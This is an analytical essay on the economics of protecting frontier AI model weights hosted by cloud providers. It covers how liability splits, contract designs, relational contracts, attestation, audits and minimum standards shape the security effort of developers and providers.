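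The reason is one step in Holmstrom's proof. Normally, a firm that lets the benefit fall by $1 saves almost $1 of effort, so the contract has to take about $1 from each firm to deter them both. But with strict complements, the last $1 of benefit requires work from both firms, perhaps 50 cents' worth each. A firm that slacks saves only its own 50 cents, while the benefit still falls by $1. The contract can therefore take 50 cents from each firm, which adds up to exactly the $1 lost. Border's version of the proof rules this out by assuming that extra effort by either party always increases output.

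Suppose that hardening a layer costs the firm that runs it 30. Hardening works only if both firms do it, and then it cuts their expected joint private loss by 80, for a joint net gain of 20.

If the two firms split the loss evenly, each gains 40 from hardening and pays 30, so both will harden if each expects the other to. But a firm that expects the other not to harden would gain nothing by spending the 30. It is therefore also stable for neither firm to harden, however they divide the loss.

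If the developer bears 80% of the loss and the provider 20%, the provider would pay 30 for hardening and gain only 16, so it doesn't harden. The developer would have gained 64 if both had hardened, but its own hardening is useless without the provider's, so it doesn't harden either. For both to harden, the provider's share of the loss has to be between 37.5% and 62.5%.

Nobody has published what share of the loss a real host would bear. Google's stake in Anthropic is capped, so Google would bear at most about 15% of a fall in Anthropic's value. Damage to Google's reputation as a cloud provider would add to that, perhaps by a lot. Without the reputational damage, the arrangement would be closer to the 80/20 split than to the even one.

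When the two firms' efforts add up, the firm with lower security costs should bear more of the loss. With strict complements, each firm has to do its own part, so the firm with the more expensive part needs the larger share. For example, if hardening cost the provider 45 and the developer 15, an even split would fail because the provider would gain only 40 from hardening. For both firms to harden, the provider would have to bear between about 56% and 81% of the loss.

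The exception still partly holds if one hardened layer gives some protection by itself. Legros (1989), in *Efficiency and Stability in Partnerships*, gave an example with two partners who can each work, at a cost of 1, or shirk. One partner working alone produces 1. It is efficient for both to work if together they produce at least 2, but no split of the output will get them both to work unless they produce at least 3. In the hardening example, a split can get both firms to harden only if one hardened layer alone cuts the loss by no more than 20. If it cut the loss by 30, hardening both would still be worth the money, but no split would achieve it, because the firms would have too much incentive to rely on each other.

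Legros also showed that partners can reach the first best if a poor result always identifies at least one partner who is not to blame, since the contract can then move money from the others to that partner. Legros and Matthews found that partners can often get close even without strict complements or such evidence. In Legros's example, two partners should each do one unit of work, but A occasionally does none and B occasionally does two. If the total is below one unit, B must have done less than agreed, and the contract can impose a heavy penalty. How close the partners get depends on how much they can afford to pay. All these results assume that luck doesn't affect the outcome, so they apply only loosely to thefts of model weights.

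The best liability rule also depends on how the two parties' efforts combine. When security depends on the sum of their efforts, Varian supports the least-cost avoider principle, which holds liable the party that can reduce the risk at the lowest cost, with a fine equal to everyone else's loss. When security depends on the weaker party's effort, strict liability, under which a party pays whether or not it was careless, generally fails. A developer promised full compensation wouldn't harden its systems, and the provider's hardening would be useless without the developer's.

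Varian's answer is a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care at the efficient level and anyone who falls below it pays the other party's loss. In the hardening example, if each firm starts with half the loss and neither hardens, each owes the other 40, so the payments cancel and each still loses 40. If only the developer hardens, the provider owes it 40, and the developer loses only the 30 it spent on hardening. Each firm therefore hardens regardless of what it expects the other to do, which removes the bad outcome that remained under the even split. In Varian's more general model, other stable outcomes remain, and the legal standard helps mainly by giving everyone the same target.

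To divide liability in proportion to how careless each party was, a court has to find out how much work each firm did, which the firms can't observe in each other. According to *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability* (2014), this rule can also lead to free riding or to attempts to shift the cost onto others, depending on the kind of precautions involved.

### More clouds, more clients

Companies often use several clouds so that one can take over when another fails. This makes the service more reliable but the weights harder to protect, because every cloud that runs the model needs a copy. If four hosts each have a 95% chance of protecting their copies, and their failures are independent, the chance that all four succeed is about 81%.

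Rauh's *The O-ring theory of the firm* studies this kind of production, in which one failure ruins the product. When the employer can see only the finished product, the bonus needed to keep each worker honest rises with the size of the team, because a worker who does everything right may still lose it through someone else's bad luck. Adding hosts should make each one more expensive to motivate for the same reason.

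Rauh also argued that members of such a team don't free ride, because any shirking ruins the product and the employer punishes everyone. This argument fits cloud security badly, because on most days nobody attacks, so a host that skips a patch usually goes unpunished.

Adding a host can also make hardening a bad investment. In the hardening example, a second cloud that also has to spend 30 would bring the total cost to 90, which is more than the 80 that hardening saves. Even a single owner of all three layers wouldn't pay for it. If hardening saved 100, it would be worth doing, but each of the three firms would have to bear at least 30% of the loss, leaving very little room for error in the contract.

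Large groups fare better in Varian's model, where adding people to a weakest-link system doesn't make it less reliable if everyone is identical. But each newcomer in that model has as much to lose as everyone else, while a new host mainly adds another place to steal the weights from. And when the cost of effort differs, the person with the highest cost sets the level of reliability for everyone, so larger groups tend to do worse. A developer that adds a young AI cloud with an immature security team could make its weights less safe everywhere, however good its other hosts are.

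Having many clients can improve a provider's incentives. Suppose two developers use the same provider, each on the 80/20 terms that failed before, and the provider can harden a shared layer for both at a single cost of 30. The provider gains 16 from each client, or 32 in total, so it is willing to harden if both developers do. This may be an important reason large clouds secure their common infrastructure well, since banks, hospitals and thousands of other customers also depend on it. Having many clients helps less with measures that only frontier weights need, such as hardware that caps how fast data can leave.

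The shared incentive also makes the two developers depend on each other. If one stops hardening, the provider's gain falls back to 16 and the provider stops too. This exposes the other developer's weights, even though the two developers have no contract with each other and may be competitors.

Intruders can also move between clients. *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (La, 2017) describes how hackers use weakly protected networks as stepping stones to better-protected, more valuable ones. On a cloud, an attacker might rent a machine or break into an ordinary customer's, then look for a flaw that gives access to a developer's machine. The ordinary customer has no reason to consider the developer's loss when deciding how much to spend on security.

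In La's model of very large networks, a member with a given number of connections suffers fewer attacks when the network as a whole is more connected, presumably because the best-connected members have more reason to protect themselves. This result may not apply to a cloud where a few clients hold far more valuable assets than the rest.

A company that handles security for all the clients could take these spillovers into account, and a cloud provider already handles part of its clients' security. But La reports that Zhao and colleagues found clients have an incentive to outsource their security this way only when there are few of them. A provider might have few enough frontier developers as clients, but an intruder could begin an attack through any of its other customers.

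## What contracts between provider and developer can repair

An obvious way to make a provider more careful is to charge it for thefts. Whether this works depends on how much the provider pays and who gets the money. Under standard cloud contracts, the provider pays almost nothing.

### What a provider pays after a breach

The *AWS Customer Agreement* (2026), the standard contract for Amazon's cloud, commits AWS to "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers secure their content, but gives no warranty that the content will be secure. Each side's liability is capped at what the customer paid for the affected services in the previous 12 months. Neither side is liable to the other for indirect damages, for lost profits, customers or goodwill, or for the value of the customer's content.

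The 12-month cap may seriously limit what an ordinary customer can recover, but a frontier developer pays so much for cloud services that its cap could be enormous. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average about $11 billion a year, more than a hundred times what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. The exclusions in AWS's standard terms matter more. A developer whose weights leak loses much of the value of its content, and later perhaps profits and customers, and the terms exclude all of these losses. The developer might recover the cost of investigating the theft if a court counted that as a direct loss.

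AWS customers agree to cover AWS's losses from outsiders' claims concerning their use of the service, and the liability cap doesn't apply to those payments. If people harmed by a stolen model sued AWS, AWS could even try to recover its losses from the developer. It is unclear whether a court would apply the clause to a theft through AWS's own layers.

Microsoft's terms are similar. Its *Microsoft Online Subscription Agreement* (2019) limits liability to direct damages of up to 12 months' fees and excludes lost profits and "loss of business information". These limits do not apply if one side violates the other's intellectual property rights. That exception might help a developer if Microsoft itself copied the weights, but probably not if an outside thief did. An older Microsoft contract, *Online Services Supplemental Terms and Conditions*, exempted breaches of confidentiality from its cap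 but kept customer data under it. Google Cloud's standard terms also limit liability to 12 months of fees.

Cloud providers also give service credits, which are discounts on the bill when a service falls below a promised level, typically because of an outage. Under Microsoft's agreement, these credits are the customer's only remedy for such a shortfall. A thief can copy weights without interrupting the service, so the developer might not receive even a credit.

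The largest customers usually negotiate their own terms. Google Cloud exempts customers from its public terms if they have signed an offline version. Law Insider, a database of contracts, lists two enterprise agreements in which Microsoft accepted a liability cap of 24 months' fees. Frontier developers' liability terms are mostly not public and may be far more generous than the standard ones. But a developer that badly needs computing capacity may have used most of its bargaining power to get chips.

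### What a provider loses outside the contract

A provider can lose much more from a theft than its contract requires it to pay. In *The Cloud Shared Irresponsibilities Model*, Rich Mogull (2024) argued that cloud providers have huge economic incentives to be better at security than their customers. A breach that reached all or most customers would destroy trust in the provider and possibly its business.

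Mogull thought providers suffer even for their customers' mistakes. In 2024 attackers stole data that Ticketmaster and Santander reportedly kept with Snowflake, a cloud data company. Snowflake attributed the attacks to customers who logged in with only a password, but its name still appeared in the headlines. After a breach at Capital One in 2019, some people wrongly blamed an AWS insider. AWS later introduced settings that make mistakes like Capital One's harder to repeat.

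Trey Herr and Bruce Schneier took the opposite view in *The Misaligned Incentives for Cloud Security* (2021). They argued that providers underinvest in security because customers bear most of the losses from a breach and rarely leave in large numbers afterward. The provider's share price dips only slightly and soon recovers. Customers also can't tell a secure cloud from an insecure one, so a provider that spends more on security wins little extra business.

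Both arguments are plausible, but neither is about the theft of one tenant's most valuable file. If the thief used a flaw in the virtualization software, every bank on the same cloud would have reason to worry, and Mogull's argument would apply. If the thief bribed a technician who looked after one developer's machines, the other customers might not care. But Herr and Schneier's evidence comes from ordinary breaches, and the theft of a frontier model would probably attract much more attention.

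A provider that owns shares in the developer also loses when the developer's value falls. In the earlier worked example, a theft costs the firms 100, each unit of effort by either firm cuts the chance of theft by ten percentage points, and the efficient effort is four units each. If the whole loss falls on the developer and the provider owns 15% of the developer, the provider has 15 at stake and supplies 0.6 units of effort instead of none. The developer still supplies four units if its managers care about the value of the whole company, so the chance of theft falls from 50% to 44%. A refund of 15 would also get 0.6 units from the provider, but the developer would cut its own effort by the same amount and the chance would stay at 50%. Shares therefore work better than a refund of the same size. However, 15% is a small stake, and a provider that competes with the developer may gain in its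 other business when the developer is harmed.

### Paying the other clients

A bigger refund wouldn't fix the problem. *Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard* (Lee, Geng and Raghunathan, 2013) proved this for managed security services, in which a company hires a specialist to help protect its systems. In the paper's model, the specialist offers each client a contract with a fixed fee and a refund after any breach. The clients accept or decline, and then the specialist and the clients each privately choose how much effort to put into security.

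A refund cannot lead both parties to make the efficient effort because of Holmstrom's budget problem. Each would have to bear the client's whole loss, and a refund only divides that loss between them.

Lee and colleagues then let the contract require a payment to an outsider. In the worked example, suppose the developer bears its whole loss and the provider must give 100 to a charity after a theft. Both firms then supply the efficient effort, as they do under Cooter and Porat's anti-insurance. But the charity pays nothing in advance for the 10 it expects to collect, so the firms' total cost is 60 instead of 50. Splitting the loss evenly would also cost them 60, so they have no reason to sign the safer contract. Lee and colleagues showed more generally that a self-interested provider will choose the contract that is best for itself and its clients, and ignore the outsider's gain.

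If the firms destroyed the money instead of giving it away, it would become part of the loss. They would then have the same problem dividing a larger loss.

Lee and colleagues' solution was for the provider to pay its other clients rather than the victim. Suppose developers A and B use the same provider, and a theft from either would cost the victim 100. If a thief takes A's weights, the provider pays 100 to B and nothing to A, and vice versa if the thief takes B's.

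The provider now loses 100 for every theft. Each developer also bears its whole loss, because the money it might receive depends only on whether the other developer is robbed. All three therefore make the efficient effort. A developer whose effort did not affect the theft can collect the money, so no outsider is needed. At the efficient efforts, each developer expects to receive 10, and the provider can add 10 to its fixed fee. The total cost is 50 per developer, the same as for a single decision-maker.

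With more clients, the provider splits the payment for each theft equally among all the clients except the victim. If thieves rob several clients, the payments add up, and each victim still receives its share of the payments for the other thefts. In an appendix, Lee and colleagues showed that bargaining power affects only the fixed fee, not these payments. But if one client's poor security endangers the others, the victim must also pay the others, because otherwise it would ignore the danger it creates.

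Anthropic and OpenAI both rent from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so under this arrangement a provider that lost Claude's weights might have to pay OpenAI. OpenAI would then profit from a rival's loss, which would give it a reason not to warn Anthropic about an attack it noticed.

Competitor B could also bribe the provider to be careless, as Eswaran and Kotwal feared an outsider would. As before, if the provider stops protecting A, B's expected gain is 40 and the provider's expected loss is only 20.

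Spreading the money more widely would help. With ten clients, each of the other nine would receive about 11 after a theft from A and would expect to gain about 4.4 if the provider stopped protecting A. At least five of them would have to combine to cover the provider's loss of 20. The payments could also go to the provider's thousands of ordinary customers, such as hospitals and retailers, which would gain nothing else from a theft and could do little to cause one.

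But the provider would then have to tell all those customers about the theft, and the victim would get nothing for reporting it. As with anti-insurance, the provider and the victim could agree to hide the theft and share the savings.

### Paying only careful clients

*Bilateral Liability-Based Contracts in Information Security Outsourcing* (Hui, Ke and colleagues, 2019) looks for a solution that needs only two parties. It begins with the 2013 breach at the US retailer Target, which lost more than 100 million customer records at a cost of $148 million. Target's security vendor, FireEye, reportedly detected the attack and alerted Target, but Target didn't act. A full refund from FireEye would have rewarded Target for ignoring the warning.

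Hui and colleagues found that compensation leads to efficient effort if the provider bears the whole loss from its own carelessness and the client can't increase its expected compensation by being careless. A plain refund, which they call loss-based liability, can't meet both conditions. Two other contracts can, as long as somebody can verify the client's effort after a breach.

Under variable liability, the client's compensation shrinks as its carelessness grows. The provider refunds this fraction of the loss:

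breach probability if both are careful ÷ breach probability given the client's actual effort

In the worked example, the developer gets the full 100 after a theft if it made four units of effort. If it made only two, the breach probability was 30% instead of 10%, so it gets a third of that, about 33. Its expected compensation is 10 either way, because a 30% chance of 33 is worth the same as a 10% chance of 100. A careless developer therefore bears all the extra risk it creates, as it would without any compensation.

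Threshold-based liability is simpler. After a theft, the provider pays the developer the full 100 if the developer put in at least four units of effort, and nothing if it put in less. Suppose the provider also puts in four units. If the developer meets the threshold, it spends 20 on effort and has no uncompensated loss. If it falls just short, it still spends almost 20 and bears an expected loss of about 10. It therefore puts in exactly four units. The provider knows it will have to pay for any theft, so it puts in four units too, and the firms reach the first best.

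If clients can endanger each other, the provider only needs to raise the threshold to cover the extra harm. This is simpler than Lee and colleagues' contract, in which victims have to pay the other clients.

Plain refunds do especially badly when a thief needs to break only one of two layers. In Hui and colleagues' version of that case, the best refund is always half the loss, even if security work is much more expensive for one party. Each party then makes half the efficient effort, so the chance that both layers hold is a quarter of its efficient level. A plain refund can work if the system can be divided into parts with separate values, because the provider can then pay for the full loss of its own part. Frontier weights are hard to divide this way, since each machine or group of machines that serves the model needs a full copy.

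Real security contracts often resemble the threshold version, but the payments are tiny. Hui and colleagues surveyed the published terms of eight providers:

| Provider | Typical payment after a failure | Does it depend on the client? |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Part of the monthly fee; an agreed sum under the premium service | For most services, yes |
| Dell SecureWorks | One thirtieth of the monthly charge | For some services |
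| Symantec | A percentage of the daily charge | No |
| Verizon | A percentage of the monthly fee, or one day's credit | For most services |
| Trustwave | One day's charge | Yes |
| BT | At most half the monthly charge | Yes |
| CenturyLink | Two days' charge | Yes |
| Orange | A percentage of the monthly charge | No |

The conditions are also much simpler than a full measure of effort. Some clients only have to keep their contact details up to date or follow a configuration guide. Among the services with a stated limit, IBM's premium service paid the most, up to $50,000 a month for breaches. None of the eight providers had to pay its other clients. Hui and colleagues read the table as evidence that the industry prefers contracts between two parties, and that providers expect to be able to check at least some of what their clients did.

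A cloud provider could check only the part of a developer's work that shows up in its logs. A thief may also delete logs, which makes a careful developer look careless. The provider would also have a strong reason to find fault, because it would avoid the whole payment if it found the developer careless. A neutral auditor would be better, although both firms would have to trust it with sensitive records.

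Hui and colleagues also worked out how much auditing error each contract can tolerate. They assumed an auditor might miss some of the client's effort but would never overstate it. Variable liability then almost always fails, because every error changes the payment. Threshold liability can still reach the first-best outcome if the contract lowers the threshold by the largest possible error, so that a fully careful client always passes.

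The auditor's error in measuring the developer's effort must be smaller than the breach probability divided by the amount that one more unit of effort would reduce that probability. In the worked example, this limit is 10% divided by 10 percentage points, or one unit, so an auditor who might miss up to one of the developer's four units is accurate enough. With a larger error, the developer could skip some work and still have a good chance of passing the audit.

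This limit gets stricter as security improves. If the breach probability under careful work were 1%, and extra effort still lowered it at a rate of ten percentage points per unit, the auditor could miss only a tenth of a unit. The benefit of extra effort would probably shrink too, which would allow a larger error. Still, the contract works best when thefts are fairly likely, but a developer guarding frontier weights wants them to be very rare.

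### When the provider cannot pay the whole loss

In the models of Lee and colleagues and Hui and colleagues, every contract that reaches the first best makes the provider liable for the client's whole loss. But according to Hui and colleagues, many real providers limit their liability to at most 12 months of revenue from the security service, and prices rise sharply if a client asks for unlimited liability. Google might survive paying for the loss of a frontier model, but a young AI cloud might go bankrupt first. A promise to pay in full would then affect the young cloud's behavior much less than if it could actually pay.

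Hui and colleagues found that when the provider's liability is capped, neither their contracts nor payments to other clients can reach the first best, because the provider has too little to lose. Their contracts do better than such payments when the two parties' efforts affect each other. For example, if the provider's work is worth more when the client is careful, a high threshold can induce both to work harder. A client that receives no compensation chooses its effort without considering how the provider will respond.

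Hui and colleagues note that a contract between two parties needs to verify only one party's effort, which could be the provider's. The developer would bear the loss unless the provider's work fell below an agreed standard, in which case the provider would pay. Hui and colleagues don't analyze this version under a cap, but the worked example suggests it would do much better than theirs. The table shows the breach probability under each contract, followed by the total expected cost.

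| Contract | No cap | Provider pays at most 50 | Provider pays at most 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plain refund | 50%; 60 | 50%; 60 | 50%; 66.4 |
| Payment to other clients | 10%; 50 | 30%; 55 | 46%; 66.2 |
| Refund only if the developer was careful | 10%; 50 | 30%; 55 | 46%; 66.2 |
| Refund only if the provider was careless | 10%; 50 | 10%; 50 | 30%; 55.2 |

The two middle rows are identical because efforts in the worked example add up and so don't affect each other.

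To see why the last contract does so well, suppose the provider can't be made to pay more than 50 and the standard is four units of effort. A provider that meets the standard spends 20 on effort and never owes the developer anything. Its cheapest way to cheat is to make two units of effort, which costs 5. The breach probability is then 30%, so it also expects to pay 15 in compensation. The total is again 20, so the provider gains nothing by cheating.

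Under this contract, a provider that meets the standard owes no payment at all, whereas under the others a little more work only makes a payment slightly less likely. The threat of a much smaller payment is therefore enough to get the provider to do the work. With a cap of 10, the standard has to drop to about two units, but the provider still does nearly five times as much work as under the two middle contracts.

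AWS's promise of "reasonable and appropriate measures" is already a standard of this kind, but it is vague, and under the exclusions AWS would owe very little for failing to meet it. A developer with some bargaining power might do better to negotiate a specific standard with moderate damages than to ask for full compensation, provided that someone could verify the provider's work after a theft.

Insurance is another possible answer to a cap, and Hui and colleagues suggest that clients use it for risks that their contracts don't cover. But insurance would give the developer less reason to be careful unless the insurer could check the developer's work. Zhao, Xue and Whinston (2013) found in *Managing Interdependent Information Security Risks* that insurance also fails to correct the poor investment that results when one firm's security affects another's. They studied risk pooling among firms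 as a possible addition to insurance.

### The value of future business

Firms often keep promises that no court could enforce, because they want to keep doing business together. Economists call such an arrangement a relational contract. It can cover conduct that both firms can observe but neither could prove to a judge, such as how quickly a provider's engineers respond to a warning.

Suppose the two firms in the worked example face the same risk every year and split any loss equally. Each promises to put in four units of effort instead of the two it would otherwise choose, and at the end of the year each finds out what the other did. Each firm's expected cost is 25 a year (20 in effort and 5 in expected loss) if both keep their promises, and 30 if both go back to two units.

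A provider that cheats while the developer keeps its promise pays only 20 that year, which saves it 5. If the developer then stops cooperating for good, the provider pays 5 a year more from then on than if both had kept their promises. It will therefore keep its promise if money a year from now is worth at least half as much to it as money today, which is true of nearly any healthy company. The same condition applies to the developer.

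The calculation assumes that the relationship has no fixed end. If both firms knew it would end in 2033, neither would have a reason to cooperate that year. Each would expect the other to cheat then, so neither would have a reason to cooperate in 2032 either, and so on back to the start. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Microsoft run to 2033, but nobody knows whether the firms will renew them, and that uncertainty helps sustain cooperation.

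A developer can also threaten to take its business elsewhere. Anthropic can't easily do this with its three largest hosts, because it owes them minimum payments even if it doesn't use the machines. It can still give new orders to the hosts it trusts most, and in 2026 it was placing large orders every few months. The threat is stronger against SpaceX because Anthropic will soon be able to cancel on 90 days' notice. But the short notice period also gives SpaceX less reason to invest in security measures that take a long time to produce benefits.

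A developer's threat to leave is weaker when computing capacity is scarce, because the provider loses little if it can rent the same machines to another developer the next day. The AI boom may therefore have made developers both more valuable as customers and easier to replace. If supply catches up with demand, providers will have more reason to keep their existing customers.

Relational contracts also depend on how quickly each firm finds out what the other did. If discovery takes three years, a cheating provider saves 5 in each of those years before it loses anything. It will then keep its promise only if it values money three years away at least half as much as money today. A firm that wants a 20% annual return would keep its promise if discovery took three years, but not if it took four. A provider's slow firmware updates could easily go unnoticed for that long if the developer has no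 way to check them.

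## What changes when effort can be checked: attestation, audits and minimum standards

Moral hazard applies only to effort that stays hidden, so making security work visible shrinks the problem, whoever pays for a theft.

Checking one firm is enough, as it is under the contract in which only a careless provider pays. If the developer can verify all of the provider's work, the developer can bear the whole loss from a theft, and nobody has to check the developer's work.

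In practice, checks cover only part of the provider's work. Suppose that work in the earlier example consists of two equally useful tasks, each costing 2.5 times the square of the effort put into it. The efficient plan is then two units of effort on each. The contract can fix effort on the visible task at two units, but it can't fix effort on the hidden one. With the best split of the loss, which puts two thirds on the developer, the breach probability falls from 50% to about 37% and the total cost falls from 60 to 56.7.

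Even that improvement can disappear if both tasks need the same engineers. Under an even split, a provider that was doing one unit of each task can meet the requirement by moving all its engineers to the visible task. It still does two units in total, so the breach probability stays at 50%, and a thief who discovers the neglected task can easily exploit it.

### What attestation proves

Attestation is a signed report from the hardware that shows which software and settings a machine is running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it works when Nvidia's Blackwell chips run alongside an Intel processor:

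1. The processor creates a protected area for the developer's virtual machine and encrypts its memory with keys that the provider's software never holds.
2. The processor takes a fingerprint of the software that loads at launch and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
3. The Nvidia chip (the GPU) starts in a confidential mode and signs a report of its own. The hardware also encrypts the links between the processor and the GPUs, and among the GPUs.
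4. The developer verifies both reports. The GPU releases its keys for the session only if the whole chain checks out.

A developer can build on this by encrypting its stored weights and sending the decryption key only to a machine that passes attestation. Someone who took over the provider's virtualization software could then copy the files but not read them. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) lists what users of such a system must still trust: Intel's and Nvidia's hardware, Intel's service for verifying reports, and standard cryptography. The list leaves out the infrastructure provider, the host's operating system and the virtualization software.

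Some of the provider's hidden work therefore becomes visible. A late firmware update, for example, should show up in the next report. Other work matters less, because a flaw in the virtualization software no longer exposes the weights by itself. The table applies this to the eight layers of a rented cloud. Its entries are inferences that assume the hardware works as its makers intend.

| Layer | What changes with attestation and developer-held keys | What stays hidden |
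|---|---|---|
| Building | Nothing | Whether guards follow procedure; whether anyone has opened a machine |
| Provider's staff | An administrator's login no longer exposes the weights | Who can physically touch the machines |
| Hardware and firmware | Developer sees the chip's identity, firmware and settings | Tampering before delivery; flaws in the chip's design |
| Management network | An intruder can switch machines off but should not be able to read the weights | Who logs in |
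| Virtualization | Control of this software no longer gives access to memory | Leaks through side channels, such as timing |
| Identities and keys | Keys go only to machines that pass | How carefully the developer guards the keys |
| Developer's code | The report identifies the exact version | Bugs in that version |
| Developer's staff | Nothing | Vetting; who falls for a phishing email |

Nearly all the new information goes to the developer. The provider learns no more than before about how carefully the developer works, and it can no longer look inside the machine. This matters little to the two firms if the developer bears most of the loss, because the developer then has its own reason to be careful.

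Attestation also brings in a third firm whose effort is hidden, the chip maker. Intel and Nvidia sell to thousands of customers and would suffer badly if their protections failed, which should make them careful. But Google and Amazon design some of the AI chips in their own clouds. A report from one of those chips would presumably be signed by the company the developer is trying to check.

Alpay and Alpay (2026) report in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* that many rented chips offer ordinary tenants no attestation. They built a partial substitute that needs no help from the provider. A program measures how long each part of the chip takes to reach each region of memory, and the pattern of delays serves as a fingerprint. With the fingerprint and network measurements, a tenant can check that it is still on the same physical chip, that the chip is the type it paid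 for, and roughly where the chip is. These checks don't show who else can access the machine.

### Where the hardware's protection ends

Physical attacks are a bigger obstacle to confidential computing than speed. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the slowdown from the encrypted link between processor and GPU at under 7% for a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and near zero for one with 70 billion. But chip makers kept the slowdown low partly by giving up resistance to physical attacks. The survey concludes that customers must still trust the cloud provider to guard the hardware.

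Researchers who build on these chips usually make the same exception. *PAL*M* (2026), which proposes a way to attest facts about large models, assumes an attacker who controls the host machine but excludes one who taps the memory connections or swaps a GPU. It also leaves side channels to other defenses.

The threat model therefore excludes a technician who tampers with the hardware, although bribery and physical access were among the main reasons for worrying about the provider. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for RAND's highest security level, lists the exclusion of physical attacks among the gaps in current commercial chips. It also notes that Blackwell relies on the main processor's protected area to isolate its memory and verify its code. An attacker who defeats the processor's protection may therefore also get past the GPU's.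 The draft calls for chips that enforce their own isolation, so that the host can't override it.

A compromised host might also leak data by running individually permitted operations in a particular sequence. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues describe two possible defenses. With a research design called Ascend-CC, the developer doesn't have to trust the main processor, and firmware checks that tasks run in an approved order. Alternatively, the developer could run only larger bundles of operations that it has verified as safe, alone and in combination. New hardware features take years, and Thiergart and colleagues warn developers to negotiate with chip makers before the designs are final.

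Security experts seem to think that ways of checking security effort are promising but need more work. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 people from industry, government and other organizations to rank work that would improve AI security. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, protocols for auditing AI companies seventh, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for a firm that sells such audits.

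### What audits observe

An auditor can check things that chip-based attestation doesn't cover, such as guard rosters, vetting files and the dates of past repairs. An auditor can also visit both firms, while attestation mostly gives information to one of them. But *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes traditional audits as snapshots and calls for automated, real-time logs instead.

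The more often audits miss a provider's failure to do the required work, the larger the penalty needed to deter it. Suppose the developer bears the whole loss from a theft, and the provider must supply four units of effort, at a cost of 20, or pay a penalty if an audit finds that it didn't. A provider that does nothing saves 20, so a penalty of 20 is enough to deter it if the audit always catches it. The penalty must be 40 if the audit catches it half the time, and 200 if the audit catches it one time in ten.

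False alarms weaken the incentive too. If the audit catches half of careless providers but fails a tenth of careful ones, doing the work lowers the chance of a penalty by only 40 percentage points, so the penalty has to rise to 50. Still, a regular audit has a big advantage over the contracts that check effort only after a breach. Its penalty doesn't depend on a theft, so it can work even when thefts are very rare.

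In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers, including their protection against theft. The lowest level matches the best current practice. At the highest, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Some conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, they warn, so they want findings to expire when conditions change. They also want research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they inspect.

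These proposals focus on the developer. To learn about the provider, a developer usually has to rely on certificates under general security standards. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers*, an auditor confirms that a customer's contracts contain audit requirements for vendors and that its policies state which duties belong to the cloud provider. This is a useful check of the paperwork, but it reveals little about the provider's daily work.

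The certificates may also cover the wrong things. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used standards, including SOC 2, ISO 27001 and several from NIST, with the needs of data centers that train frontier models. It concluded that the standards work well in the settings their writers had in mind, but that AI training was not one of them. The gaps include:

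- **Traffic.** Ordinary defenses inspect data entering and leaving a building. In a training cluster, enormous volumes move between chips inside it, where there may be no point at which to inspect them.
- **Management network.** An intruder who takes over the tools that control the machines can spread across the whole cluster.
- **Checkpoints.** Training runs regularly save copies of the model so that they can recover from a crash. Each copy is as useful to a thief as any other file of weights, but existing standards don't adequately cover access to them.
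- **Emissions.** Few standards outside classified work recommend enough protection against spies who read the signals that equipment gives off.

A provider could therefore pass an honest audit even if no one checked who can copy a model checkpoint. The Foundation for American Innovation says developers and operators must currently either treat AI data centers like ordinary ones or improvise. It recommends adding AI-specific requirements to proven standards. But its analysis covers only sites with one owner and one tenant, and it warns that other ownership arrangements complicate the problem.

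The NIST draft covers shared sites. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" in which the people who use a model, the firm that owns it and the firm that operates the data center each need protection from the others. They recommend confidential computing, among other measures, but leave buildings, staff and supply chains to a separate project. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), says the draft treats security as a shared responsibility but emphasizes the operator's obligations more. The draft is voluntary, though earlier NIST publications have ended up in government contracts.

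### When a minimum standard lets the other firm relax

A government can also set a minimum level of security and penalize any firm that falls below it. A minimum for one firm can raise or lower the other's effort, depending on how their defenses combine.

In the earlier example, each layer has a 50% chance of holding, an upgrade to 90% costs 12, and a theft costs the firms 100. If breaking either layer is enough for a theft and the firms split the loss evenly, each may wait for the other to upgrade first. A rule that forces the provider to upgrade solves this problem, because the developer then gains by upgrading too.

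If the thief must break both layers, a minimum standard for one firm can make a breach more likely. Suppose the developer bears 80% of the loss. An upgrade is worth 16 to the developer, so it upgrades. The provider doesn't, and the breach probability is 5%. Now a rule forces the provider to raise its layer's chance of stopping the thief from 50% to 65%. The developer's upgrade is then worth only 11.2, less than it costs, so the developer drops it and the breach probability rises to 17.5%. The provider's minimum would have to reach 90% to bring the breach probability back to 5%. Requiring 90% from both firms would lower it to 1%.

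With confidential computing, a thief who breaks the provider's software also has to defeat the chip's protection or steal the developer's key. This should reduce the overall risk, but it gives each firm more opportunity to rely on the other.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found a similar effect in a model of ordinary AI safety. One firm builds a general-purpose AI model and chooses how safe to make it, and a specialist then adapts it and can make it safer. In their simplest example, each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, and the two split revenue equal to the final safety level. If they split it equally, each adds 0.25, for a total of 0.5.

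Suppose a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49. The firms already exceed that level, but the rule lets the first firm add nothing, knowing that the specialist must supply the whole 0.49 or leave the market. The first firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, the specialist's falls to about 0.005, and safety drops to 0.49. With revenue still shared equally, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 would lower safety to the floor. Laufer and colleagues also let the firms renegotiate their shares, and the rule still reduced safety.

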